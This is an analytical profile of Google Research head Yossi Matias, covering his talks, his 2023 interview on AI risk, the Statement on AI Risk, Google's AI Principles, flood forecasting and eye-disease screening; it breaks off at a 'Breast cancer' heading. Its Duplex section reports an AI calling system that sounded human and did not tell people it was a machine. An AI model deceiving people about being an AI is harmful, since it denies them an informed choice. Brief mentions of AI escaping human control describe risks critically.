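# Yossi Matias's keynotes and interviews on AI's societal impact

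## Who Yossi Matias is and where he speaks about AI

Yossi Matias is an Israeli computer scientist and a vice president of Google. Since May 2024 he has headed Google Research, which is separate from Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's Gemini models. In talks, essays and interviews he argues that AI is already saving lives, that it will extend the work of scientists and other professionals, and that it needs responsible development and oversight. Most of his examples come from projects that his own teams run.

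### From Tel Aviv to Google Research

Before joining Google, Matias was a research scientist at Bell Labs, a visiting professor at Stanford and a member of the computer science faculty at Tel Aviv University, according to his Google Research staff page, *Yossi Matias*. His best-known theoretical work is on streaming algorithms, which estimate properties of a data set too large to store. They read the data once and keep only a small summary, called a sketch. This work won him the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science.

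Matias joined Google in 2006 as head of its development centre in Tel Aviv. A second centre, in Haifa, had its own head until 2008, and the two merged under Matias in 2009, as Globes' *Google Israel R&D head Yossi Matias moving to global role* recounts. By Google's count, the combined centre grew to more than 2,500 staff. For much of this time he was also one of the leaders of Google Search, where his work included Autocomplete and Google Trends. He also led work on Duplex, a system that makes phone calls for users.

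Two other jobs from those years matter more for what he now says in public. He was the founding lead of AI for Social Good, Google's programme for applying AI to humanitarian and environmental problems, and of Crisis Response, which gives people information during emergencies. In December 2024 he told Tech Brew, in *This Google exec says we're in a 'golden age' of tech research*, that people had viewed Google's SOS Alerts more than four billion times. He also said this work led him to flood forecasting, because people were turning to Google during disasters, including some for which nobody had a useful warning to pass on.

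Matias got his present job in a reorganisation. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in an email that Globes printed that every team building AI models would move into Google DeepMind. Google Research kept computing systems (including quantum computing), the foundations of machine learning and algorithms, and "applied science and society". Matias took over this narrower division, reporting to James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society. He therefore speaks for the part of Google responsible for basic research and useful applications, while Google DeepMind is responsible for the most powerful models. Their work overlaps somewhat, since he also credits his teams with making Gemini faster and more accurate.

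### Talks, interviews and posts since 2023

Although the Israeli news site Ynet called Matias one of the industry's most reclusive figures in 2023, he has spoken in public often since then. Much of what he has said is hard to find verbatim.

*Yossi Matias*, his presenter page for the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH Asia 2023, contains only a biography. It is useful mainly as a record of his role shortly before the promotion, when he led research on health, conversational AI and the climate crisis and oversaw Google's research centre in Africa.

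Google's health event, The Check Up, is better documented. Google Health's *The Check Up* includes a recording of his 2024 talk on health equity and MedLM, a family of language models for medicine. Google Health also has a recording of his 2025 talk, "From Innovation to Impact in Health AI". According to posts by DeSalvo (2024), Google's chief health officer, and by Google (2025), the two events took place on 19 March 2024 and 18 March 2025. Both audiences had come to hear about Google's health products. Google Health's *Health research publications* lists a post he wrote on 22 May 2025 for Google I/O, the company's developer conference.

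In October 2025 Google Research held its main public event, Research@, in Mountain View. Matias described it in *Accelerating the magic cycle of research breakthroughs and real-world applications* (2025), and while there he recorded an episode of the Big Technology Podcast with its host, Alex Kantrowitz. The subjects were geospatial models, cancer genomics and quantum computing.

On 10 December 2025, Matias gave the Dertouzos Distinguished Lecture, an hour-long talk titled "The Magic Cycle of Research in the AI Era", to an academic audience at MIT's computer science laboratory. MIT CSAIL's *Dertouzos Distinguished Lecture* (2025) includes the abstract and a biography, but no transcript or recording.

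He most recently spoke on a large stage at EmTech Future 2026, a conference that the magazine MIT Technology Review ran at MIT for up to 500 people in person and others on a livestream. His half-hour session on 29 September was part of the opening programme. MIT Technology Review's *When AI Meets Everything* (2026) says the session was about how AI is starting to reshape biology, infrastructure, manufacturing and science. MIT Technology Review's *Explore the EmTech Future Agenda* (2026) advertises on-demand recordings from the conference.

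There are fewer press interviews. Besides Tech Brew's, there is CTech's *Head of Google Research*, a June 2026 conversation about AI and scientists. CTech is the English edition of the Israeli financial daily Calcalist. The speaker profiles add little. ASU+GSV Summit's *Yossi Matias* announces him for an education conference, and *Yossi Matias* from WMO, the UN's weather agency, is a biography with no event or date.

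There is little record of Matias speaking at the largest gatherings on AI policy. Asianet Newsable's *Google VP hails AI for social good talks* (2026) names Pichai and another vice president, Parthasarathy Ranganathan, as the Google speakers at the February 2026 AI summit in India. Matias writes that the World Economic Forum recognised a Google toolkit for building health apps, but he doesn't mention speaking there.

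In nearly all of this material, Matias is an executive describing his own division's work, either in prepared talks or in edited interviews. Tech Brew notes that it edited its conversation for length and clarity. Even the biographies come from one source, since the EmTech speaker page, MIT Technology Review's *Yossi Matias*, has the same text as Google's staff page. These sources are good evidence of what Matias believes and what he wants credit for, but much weaker evidence that a given project works. Evidence that a project works has to come from the trials and published papers behind it.

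### The magic cycle and the golden age

Most of these appearances share an idea Matias calls the "magic cycle" of research. According to the abstract of the MIT lecture, a real-world problem prompts basic research, the research produces a solution, and the solution raises new scientific questions, which restart the cycle. In his October 2025 post, he emphasizes the last step, saying that his teams find out what to study next by putting research into use.

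Matias's research was already growing out of practical problems before he joined Google. According to Google Research, his prize-winning work on data streams came from the difficulty of running what were then the world's largest data warehouses, and it helped found a field of theory.

Tech Brew used the phrase for the time between a research finding and its practical application, whereas Matias usually means a loop. He answered the question as asked and explained why that time is getting shorter. The technology now lets researchers bring ideas together very quickly, he said, and potential users have changed too. Teachers at a recent Google event were asking for AI tools, and people in healthcare, which he called traditionally slow to adopt anything new, had become interested. He added that technology companies have learned to integrate and test new methods sooner, and to build systems that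 can adapt to the next change.

By October 2025, Matias was saying that the cycle was speeding up because of more powerful models, "agentic" tools (software that carries out many steps of a task on its own) and open platforms. He no longer listed eager users, and every tool he named was Google's. This may only be because he was writing up a company event. The 2024 explanation is more persuasive because it accounts for the fact that a hospital or a school has to want a technology before research can reach anyone.

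He also told Tech Brew that he chooses projects by weighing the good a success would do against his teams' ability to achieve it. His main example was flood forecasting, which experts had told him was too hard. He volunteered that his teams have made far less progress on earthquake prediction, though they have published a paper on it in *Scientific Reports*.

Matias doesn't say how long one turn of the cycle used to take or takes now, so it is hard to tell whether the cycle is getting shorter. He compares only single steps, claiming in his review of 2025, for example, that Google's Earth AI models can produce insights in minutes that once took years of research. Several of the results he celebrates had long histories. DeepSomatic, a tool that finds cancer-causing variants in a tumour's DNA, builds on ten years of genomics research at Google, and the quantum computing results go back to physics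 from the 1980s. At most, these examples support the claim that the last stretch, from a working method to something people use, has become quick in fields where the slow groundwork was already done. That would be a real change, but a smaller one than research speeding up in general.

AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and reasons about their diagnosis, is a useful test because one can follow it from laboratory to clinic. In October 2025 Matias wrote that it performed on a par with primary care doctors, and that a hospital partnership would evaluate it with real patients. He did not mention there that actors had played the patients in the comparison, though he did in his December review. The trial with real patients has since appeared in *The Lancet*, and Google Research lists it among his publications. At a single centre, 98 people completed both a conversation with AMIE and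 the doctor's appointment that followed. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and they noted one hallucination, a statement the system had made up. Doctors who had read the transcript beforehand found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases.

The study, paid for by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had no comparison group, so it shows that the approach is feasible but not that patients do better. It is still far stronger evidence than a line in a keynote. Matias seems to agree in principle, since another paper on his publication list argues that benchmarks cannot create trust in clinical AI and that trust has to come from prospective studies in real clinics.

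The companion phrase, "golden age," was in the headline of the Tech Brew interview, in the abstract at MIT, and in a text Matias signed for a Google health report. At MIT he defined it by what he called the unprecedented scope and speed with which basic breakthroughs turn into practical effects. The golden age is therefore the acceleration of the magic cycle, and it needs the same evidence. Because the claim is about how fast discoveries get used, one could accept it and still doubt that scientists are making more important discoveries than before.

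### The annual reviews

Each December Matias publishes a long review of the division's year. These reviews are the fullest written account of how he sees the work, although he signs them on behalf of everyone in the division.

The first since he took over, *Google Research 2024* (2024), came out nine days after the Tech Brew interview. It has the same frame, though without the phrases "magic cycle" and "golden age". He writes that his teams made breakthroughs and "translated them into impact", at scales from computing to the whole planet. Its clearest example of research reaching users quickly is speculative decoding, which lets a language model compute several tokens (the fragments of text it produces) in parallel. By his account, it made output two to three times faster with no loss of quality, and Google and the rest of the industry adopted it. Other items are much further from use. Willow,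 a quantum chip, took under five minutes to finish a calculation that he says would take a leading supercomputer 10 septillion years, but the calculation was a benchmark.

The slogans are more prominent in *Google Research 2025* (2025), which opens by saying the "magic cycle" is accelerating and closes by declaring a golden age, in terms close to those of the MIT abstract from eight days earlier. "Magic cycle" has since spread beyond Matias's own posts and talks, and in 2026 Google Research's home page used it as a motto.

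Matias told Tech Brew that his questions for 2025 included how to make language models much more efficient and their answers more consistent and factual. A year later, in the 2025 review, he reported on both, with new methods for speeding up models and a set of factuality tests called FACTS, which Google had helped to create. Gemini 3 Pro came first among 15 models on those tests, with a score of 68.8. The review says users "can be confident" that Google's AI products give answers grounded in world knowledge. The ranking supports a claim that Gemini was more factual than its rivals, but a score well short of perfect does not justify that much confidence in any single answer.

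In his October 2025 post, Matias was optimistic that real-world applications of quantum computing would begin to appear within five years. He rarely gives dates for his forecasts, and most of his other statements about the future are harder to check. For instance, he expects AI to become "an essential partner and collaborator", with humans "at the steering wheel", but does not spell out which decisions people should keep.

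Both reviews discuss made-up answers, leaks of private data, and models that serve some languages and cultures badly. The 2024 review also describes a method for checking whether a medical tool works equally well for different groups of patients. Matias presents each of these problems as a research problem on which his teams are making progress. Neither review mentions the larger dangers he discussed with Ynet in 2023.

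## The 2023 interview on AI's dangers and the statement he signed

Matias gave his fullest public account of AI's dangers in an interview with Ynet, published as Wullman's *Every young person should grasp the concept of artificial intelligence*. The interview dates from September 2023, since Wullman mentions that the US government's trial of Google over its search business had begun that week. Matias was then vice president for engineering and research, and he took over Google Research eight months later.

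### What he told Ynet

Wullman asked how Matias could be so hopeful about AI, including its effect on jobs, and still sign a letter warning about it. Matias replied that his hope was the reason for the warning. He said AI saves lives and is "too important to be left without oversight". He also worried about poor oversight. Pichai had made similar points in the *Financial Times* that May, saying that AI is too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well.

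Matias named two dangers, malicious use and unforeseen results, but gave no example of either. He assumed that people with malicious intent would also get hold of the technology, so society has to work out how to prevent dangerous uses. He said the danger was big enough to sound the alarm now, but that he had signed the statement because society needs to act responsibly, not because he was afraid. He wanted a global debate that included the public as well as experts from industry and academia. He did not believe existential dangers were "right around the corner", but he thought technology was advancing so fast that people needed to think about them already.

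Matias argued for oversight but did not say what it would consist of, who should do it, or whether anyone should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. He did not list governments among the participants, though he may have taken their involvement for granted. He was more specific about education, saying that every young person should understand the idea of AI, whatever their future job, and that engineers should have some grounding in ethics. A debate that includes the public would need something like this education.

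### Which letter he signed

Wullman doesn't name the letter, but he describes one in which more than 1,120 scientists, researchers and executives warned of the risk of losing control over civilisation. Those details match *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The phrase about losing control comes from a question in the letter. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), published in the letter's first days, gives a similar number of signatories.

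Matias signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released it on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatories, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. In October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* listed him as "Yossi Matias, VP Engineering and Research, Google".

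By January 2026 the Center for AI Safety was showing only 50 signatories, and Matias was no longer among them. This doesn't suggest that he withdrew, since hundreds of other names were also gone. The 50 were the first 49 people on the older list, in the same order, plus the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks.

Matias does not seem to have signed the pause letter. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's unofficial copy of the early list, has 1,377 entries, more than the number Ynet gave, and he is not among them. Several Google and DeepMind employees are, including Nancy Chang, a Google research scientist who also signed the Statement. The copy repeats some names, and the letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, so Matias could have added his later. The Center for AI Safety had a stricter procedure for the Statement, confirming each signatory by email or personal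 contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

His answer to Wullman also fits the Statement better, because he talked about existential danger and the need for a debate and never mentioned stopping anything. Wullman most likely confused two letters published about two months apart.

The mistake makes Matias sound more radical than he was. The pause letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large computing resources. It was still narrower than its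 reputation, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explained that the aim was not to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. Even so, a Google vice president who signed it would have been asking his own employer to stop training its most advanced models.

The Statement did not commit its signatories to any measure. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hendrycks kept it short on purpose. He thought a longer text would bury the main message and give people small details to object to, and he hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, but he signed the Statement, which has no detail. Meyer suspected that the lack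 of detail was what attracted company leaders, because they could advertise the power of their technology without limiting what they might do next.

That suspicion doesn't explain every signature. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist with no AI company to promote, also signed, and told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier. Matias's signature is good evidence that he takes the risk seriously, but Meyer's point means that one can infer almost nothing from it about which restrictions he would accept.

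Matias's signature was fairly ordinary among Google's AI leaders, though Wullman presents it as surprising for someone so senior in the company's AI work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the Statement, and so did James Manyika, to whom Matias now reports. Other signatories included Marian Croak, the vice president in charge of Google's centre for responsible AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

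### Whether his reasons fit the Statement

Matias signed a warning about extinction and then told a journalist that existential dangers were not close. These positions are compatible, since the Statement gives no date or probability and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments prepare for without expecting either next year. How early they should start depends partly on how long the preparation takes. If building working international oversight took ten years, a danger fifteen years away would already call for action.

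When the Statement came out, Hendrycks made a longer version of the argument in Matias's remark about the speed of technology. He said it was "not too early" to set up guardrails and institutions for risks from future systems. His example was COVID-19, since the public had paid little attention to pandemics before it arrived.

The dangers Matias named fit the statement less closely. Hendrycks listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, and said that governments and companies *also* had to confront a threat to human existence. Malicious use was the first danger on Matias's mind. It could lead to extinction, for example if a capable AI system helped somebody design a pandemic, and "unforeseen results" could include people losing control of an AI system, but Matias made neither connection. Someone who thought AI could never cause extinction might have given the same reasons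 for oversight. Only his comment about existential dangers bears directly on the sentence he signed, and he seems to have meant that they are real but some way off.

Lila Ibrahim, another Google DeepMind executive who signed, has taken a similar position more recently. Asked about the odds that AI will wipe out humanity, she said they were not zero and that anything more precise would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about the risk. Other signatories have given numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go very badly, a broader outcome than extinction. People with quite different expectations could therefore agree on the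 Statement, and Matias did not tell Wullman where he stood. He also did not say how many years he meant by "around the corner", so his remark, now three years old, is hard to check.

Some critics rejected the focus on extinction. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer was similarly concerned that talk of long-term risks draws attention away from propaganda and bias. This objection has less force against Matias's interview than against the Statement, because he brought up bias and privacy himself, but it does apply to how he dealt with them, which was to describe Google's own rules.

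The debate over slowing AI down has since shifted to positions between those of the two 2023 texts. In July 2026, staff from several AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools that would let the world "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, Fortune (2026) reported. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. Matias appears to have made no public statement on slowing AI development since September 2026, when Hassabis backed a call to do so.

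### The AI Principles

Matias told Wullman that Google's approach requires responsible development "right from the planning stage". As evidence, he cited the Google AI Principles, which he said cover ethics, fairness, privacy and accessibility. In the printed interview he dates them to 2007, but Google published them in June 2018. The error, whether his or Ynet's, obscures their origin. Google wrote them partly in response to protests that spring by thousands of its employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage.

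In the 2018 version, Google set seven objectives for its AI work, such as avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and remaining accountable to people. It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. Matias drew on the objectives in his summary but did not mention the prohibitions, which dealt most directly with dangerous use.

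Google dropped those four prohibitions in February 2025. Manyika and Hassabis, who had both signed the Statement on AI Risk, explained the change in a joint post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. In place of the prohibitions, Google promised human oversight, due diligence and work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

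Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning limits it had set for itself, and said the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and union leader, criticised the company for making the change without input from employees or the public.

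Google can fairly reply that a democratic government may have good reasons to want AI for defence, and that a flat ban didn't distinguish between military uses. The aims Matias listed in 2023, such as avoiding bias and protecting privacy, also remain in the new version. The objection from Human Rights Watch is harder to answer because it applies whether or not the new policy is better. A company that can rewrite its own rules doesn't provide the kind of oversight Matias seemed to mean when he told Wullman that outsiders should take part in the debate.

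Bard, the chatbot Google has since renamed Gemini, raises a different doubt about planning-stage responsibility. Wullman complained that it often gave absurd answers. Matias agreed that it made mistakes, and said Google therefore labelled it an experiment and advised people to verify facts. He added that two years earlier he wouldn't have foreseen that the world was ready to use imperfect AI, but that once you understand how much people want it, "you adapt". The label and advice were sensible, but they left users to catch some of the errors, and by his own account public demand had changed his view of what was ready for release.

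### Google Duplex and the duty to disclose

Matias also told Wullman that Duplex, a phone-calling system, was a milestone in AI's ability to hold a conversation. He didn't mention the argument it had started. On 8 May 2018, at Google I/O, Pichai played recordings of Duplex phoning a hair salon to book an appointment and a restaurant to ask about a table. The voice paused and said "um" like a person. The people who answered were never told they were talking to a machine, and they gave no sign of noticing.

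Matias and Yaniv Leviathan, a Google engineer, described the technology in a blog post the same day. Duplex used a neural network trained on anonymised phone conversations. Its inputs were a transcript of what the other person had just said, features of the sound, the conversation so far and the details of the booking. Google trained the system only for a few narrow tasks, and it could not chat about anything else. The hesitations helped cover processing delays, and in Google's user studies they made conversations sound more natural. If Duplex detected that it couldn't complete a call, it handed over to a human operator.

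So Google had planned for some kinds of failure from the beginning, but its plan for being honest with the person answering the phone was much vaguer. Matias and Leviathan wrote that transparency was key to a good experience, that they wanted to be clear about the intent of a call, and that they would experiment with the right approach over the following months. Being clear about intent, such as booking a haircut at noon, does not require the caller to reveal that it is a computer.

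The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration horrifying. In her view, Google had built a machine that pretended to be human and had added the "um"s to deceive whoever picked up. The natural voice can reasonably be defended, since a receptionist loses very little by taking a genuine booking from a machine, and a stilted robotic voice would have made the call more tiresome for both sides. But that doesn't justify not telling the receptionist that a machine was speaking, which left them no chance to decide whether to continue or to let Google record the call.

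Within days Google promised to build disclosure into the product and called what it had shown an early demonstration. When reporters tried Duplex that June, it introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and said it was recording. Google published its AI Principles the same month, too late to guide the original demonstration. To their credit, Matias and Leviathan had raised transparency before the critics did, but it took a public outcry to settle that transparency would mean a sentence or two of disclosure at the start of each call.

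## Flood warnings and medical screening as proof of benefit

Matias told Ynet in 2023 that AI saves lives, citing flood forecasts and medical screening among his examples, and he has relied on both ever since. They also appear in his most general statement of the case, an essay for The Bridge, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. In that essay, *AI's Capabilities Make It a Powerful Tool for Driving Societal Impact*, Matias, Hassidim and Nelson (2025) argue that AI can help with problems in climate, health, education and accessibility that nobody could solve before. They support this almost entirely with examples, nearly all of them Google's.

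They also attach conditions. They list made-up answers, bias, privacy and security as legitimate concerns, and they want society to put "checks and regulations in place", though they don't say which. They are more specific about medicine, where they say developers should pilot their tools in real clinics, under medical guidance and with patients from diverse backgrounds. In poorer countries, developers also have to plan for unreliable internet connections, a lack of trained staff and the care that patients need after a diagnosis. These are good conditions for judging the examples, since an accurate model can still fail to meet any of them.

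### From a forest fire to a global flood model

Matias traces the flood work to December 2010, when a forest fire broke out on Mount Carmel in northern Israel. He told Wullman that he saw the smoke from Google's office in Haifa, searched Google for information and found nothing. His team first responded with SOS Alerts, which combine the latest news, the location of a disaster and emergency phone numbers. The team later used satellite images to show hourly where a fire was.

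Floods were harder because a warning is only useful before the water arrives. Experts discouraged Matias because they thought there were too many variables. Google started with a pilot around Patna, India, in 2018 and later moved to a global model.

The experts had reasons for their pessimism. Hydrologists normally fit a model to a river using years of measurements from a gauge, an instrument that records its level or flow, and only a few per cent of the world's river basins have one. The field's international association made rivers without gauges its main problem from 2003 to 2012 and concluded that it had made little progress, as Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*. But Matias exaggerated when he told Tech Brew that nobody had a prediction. Although places with little data lacked reliable forecasts, the developers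 of the European Union's Global Flood Awareness System, GloFAS, published a description of it in 2013, five years before Google's pilot.

Google's flood forecasting coverage has grown quickly. Matias told Ynet in September 2023 that it reached 80 countries. Google counted 460 million people in the covered areas in *Helping more people stay safe with flood forecasting*. In December 2024 he cited 100 countries and 700 million people. The current figures, from a post he wrote for Google in July 2026, are more than 150 countries and 2 billion people.

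Some of the last increase may come from a change in what Google counts. Google's *How we’re helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting* reported that specialists could already get forecasts for 150 countries, using "virtual gauges" for places with little data, when the headline figure was still 100 countries. The 2 billion figure also applies only to the most significant floods.

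### Forecasting a river that nobody measures

Google's team trained a single model on data from 5,680 gauges around the world, instead of fitting a separate model to each river. The model learns how rain, snow and temperature affect streamflow in many kinds of landscape. It can apply what it has learned to a river without a gauge using only the weather and a description of the land upstream, both of which are available almost everywhere.

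The model consists of two LSTMs, a kind of neural network that retains information as it processes a sequence. One processes the past 365 days of weather, so it can account for slow influences such as soaked ground or accumulated snow. The other processes the weather forecast for the coming week and produces a range of likely flows for each day. The team takes the middle of that range and averages the results of three separately trained copies. A different model then predicts which land the water will cover, as Hunt (2026) explains in *Ask a Scientist*.

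Nearing and colleagues simulated rivers without gauges by splitting the gauges into ten groups and making predictions for each group with a model trained on the other nine. They also kept the test years out of the training data. The test was easier for GloFAS because its operators had already calibrated it on some of the rivers and years in the comparison.

Google's model still beat GloFAS at 70% of gauges for floods of a size expected about once in two years. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. Its advantage was smaller for ten-year floods, where it did better at 49% of gauges and equally well at another 27%.

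Matias co-wrote the paper, but so did staff of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs GloFAS. *AIFL* (2026), which describes a newer global river model that the Centre's researchers helped develop, also treats Google's model as a strong benchmark. Matias's statement to Ynet that the forecasts were more accurate than earlier efforts is therefore well supported, at least in comparison with the leading global system.

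Whether they are accurate in absolute terms is another matter. The researchers measured precision, the share of predicted floods that happened, and recall, the share of actual floods that the model predicted. They combined the two into an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect model scores 1. For five-year floods, Google's model averaged between 0.21 in South America and 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, while GloFAS ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. If precision and recall were both 0.21, about four in five predicted floods would not happen, and the model would miss about four in five real ones. The test was strict, since a prediction counted only if it came within two days of the flood, and Google has improved the model since. Even so, Matias (2025) is generous when he writes in *From research to climate resilience* that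 Google can "accurately forecast" river floods around the world up to a week ahead.

In his July 2026 post, Matias described a pilot with the UN's weather agency and national services in Czechia, Nigeria, Uruguay and Vietnam. He reported that adding local streamflow data significantly improved the forecasts, including those for nearby areas without gauges.

### People covered and people warned

"Covered" means someone lives where Google makes forecasts. WorldPop, which produces detailed population maps, explains that Google lays its flood risk maps over the population data and counts the people. The total includes people who have never heard of Flood Hub and people who have not had a flood since it launched.

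The best evidence on what happens after a forecast comes from Bihar, a flood-prone state in northern India. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered a randomised trial covering 319 of the state's panchayats, local councils that each include a few villages. In 160 of them, trained volunteers passed on Google's alerts by loudspeaker, by phone and from door to door. The other 159 had no volunteers, but Android phones there received the same alerts.

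IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) found that in the 2023 season, households in the volunteer areas were 71% more likely to receive any alert and 83% more likely to receive one before the water came. They also spent 35.5% less on treating illness. These early results come from household surveys and don't include deaths.

Matias used the trial in a talk in London in June 2025. O'Neill reports in *AI for Earth* that Matias credited the rollout of the alerts with a 35% drop in spending on illness and an 8% rise in household economic well-being. But both groups had Google's alerts on their phones, so the trial measured the effect of adding volunteers. The 8% figure is also hard to trace. IDinsight reports a small gain of 0.16 standard deviations on an index of economic well-being, and only among the households with the worst flooding.

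Google still deserves part of the credit, because the volunteers could not have issued warnings without forecasts. But the size of the difference suggests that phone alerts alone achieve little in places like rural Bihar. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* reports that only about one in five people used a smartphone in a 2019 survey of flood-affected villages there.

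A warning may also reach people who can't afford to act on it. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) reports that many households in the Nigerian state of Kogi know a flood is coming but lack the money or transport to protect themselves. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, has tried to fix this by using Google's forecasts to decide when to pay. In 2024 it sent $105 each to 3,250 people in Kogi in the weeks before the flood peaked, and paid another 1,400 shortly afterwards. Some recipients used the money to move children to higher ground or build rafts for their food and crops.

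GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) also reports that weekly incomes more than doubled and that the share of recipients short of food fell from 97% to 7%. Google has repeated versions of these figures. The figures compare the same people before and after, with no comparison group, and the recipients had also received a second payment of $210. Large cash payments to very poor people would probably have helped even without a forecast.

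A trial planned for 2026 in northern Bangladesh could separate these effects. Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* describes four groups of families: one would get cash before a flood, one would get cash afterwards, one would get only a warning, and one would get nothing. The warning-only group matters most for Matias's argument. Google's philanthropic arm is helping to pay for the trial.

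Google's forecasts have plausibly saved lives already, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many lives Flood Hub has saved. Earlier research, which Nearing and colleagues cite, found that early warning systems can cut flood deaths by up to 43%. That figure applies to whole systems, including the people who deliver the warnings and organise evacuations.

### Flash floods and earthquakes

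In December 2024 Matias told Tech Brew that Google had solved "a good part" of flood forecasting but had a lot left to do on flash floods. Flash floods cause about 85% of flood deaths, according to a UN estimate quoted in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026). The river model behind Matias's figures for 2023 and 2024 did not address flash floods.

In March 2026, Google began forecasting flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead. Cities rarely have sensors that record these floods, so Google had no measurements to train on. It used Gemini to identify 2.6 million past floods in more than five million news reports and trained a model on them.

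The results are useful but rough. The model works on squares 20 kilometres across, which is too coarse to warn individual streets within a city, and it leaves out thinly populated areas. The team estimated that the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings, scored in the same way, catch 22% of major floods with a precision of 44%. Google's model does about as well in many of the countries that flood most often. That is impressive for places without weather radar, though it also means most flash floods would still come without a warning. Many African countries have too few recorded floods to judge the model properly.

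Matias wrote in July 2026 that warning people about earthquakes effectively "remains a critical challenge". Google's Android alert system uses phones as small seismometers to detect an earthquake that has already begun, then warns people farther away before the shaking reaches them. He wrote that when earthquakes hit Venezuela in June 2026, the system gave millions of people outside the epicentre seconds to take cover. The people closest to an earthquake, who are usually in the most danger, get little or no benefit.

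### Eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It often has no symptoms until a late stage, but doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find it early. Detecting it is a much simpler computing problem than forecasting a flood, because the evidence is already in a photograph of the eye.

Matias told CTech in June 2026 that Google had shown ten years earlier, in the medical journal JAMA, that machine learning could identify diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Gulshan et al., 2016) also covered diabetic retinopathy. Gulshan and colleagues trained a neural network to identify patients whose retinopathy or macular edema was serious enough to need a specialist, using about 128,000 images that eye doctors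 had graded. At a setting that favoured catching disease, the network found 97.5% and 96.1% of these cases in two separate sets of images and correctly cleared about 93% of the others.

The screening system worked less smoothly in clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is an observational study of nurses using Google's system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months because they were not clear enough to grade. Many nurses had to photograph patients' eyes in rooms they couldn't darken. Patients with rejected images were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong, and for some that meant a long trip and a day without pay. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

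The software's refusal to grade blurred images was a sensible precaution, but it burdened patients in a way that a test on images already collected could not have revealed. Five years later, Matias and his co-authors listed unreliable internet and follow-up care among the practical challenges in The Bridge.

The next major study was much more favourable. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists who graded the images found 84.8%. Both correctly ruled out sight-threatening disease in about 95% of the patients who didn't have it. These results from working clinics are strong evidence for Matias's claim to Ynet that the system can match a specialist's examination.

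Matias describes a visit to Bangkok, where he saw patients sit down at a machine and get a result within two minutes. (He told Ynet the visit was in December 2022, but his remark to CTech puts it about a year later, so he may have gone twice.) Two minutes is believable with a clear photograph and a good connection, and it is an improvement on sending images away and waiting weeks for an answer. He told CTech that the diagnosis "can save them from blindness", which is true if the patient then gets treatment. Matias and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the system had screened more than 600,000 people, and that Google's partners hoped to reach six million in India and Thailand over ten years. They didn't say how many of the people screened had the disease or received treatment, and without those numbers one can't estimate how many had kept their sight.

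### Breast cancer

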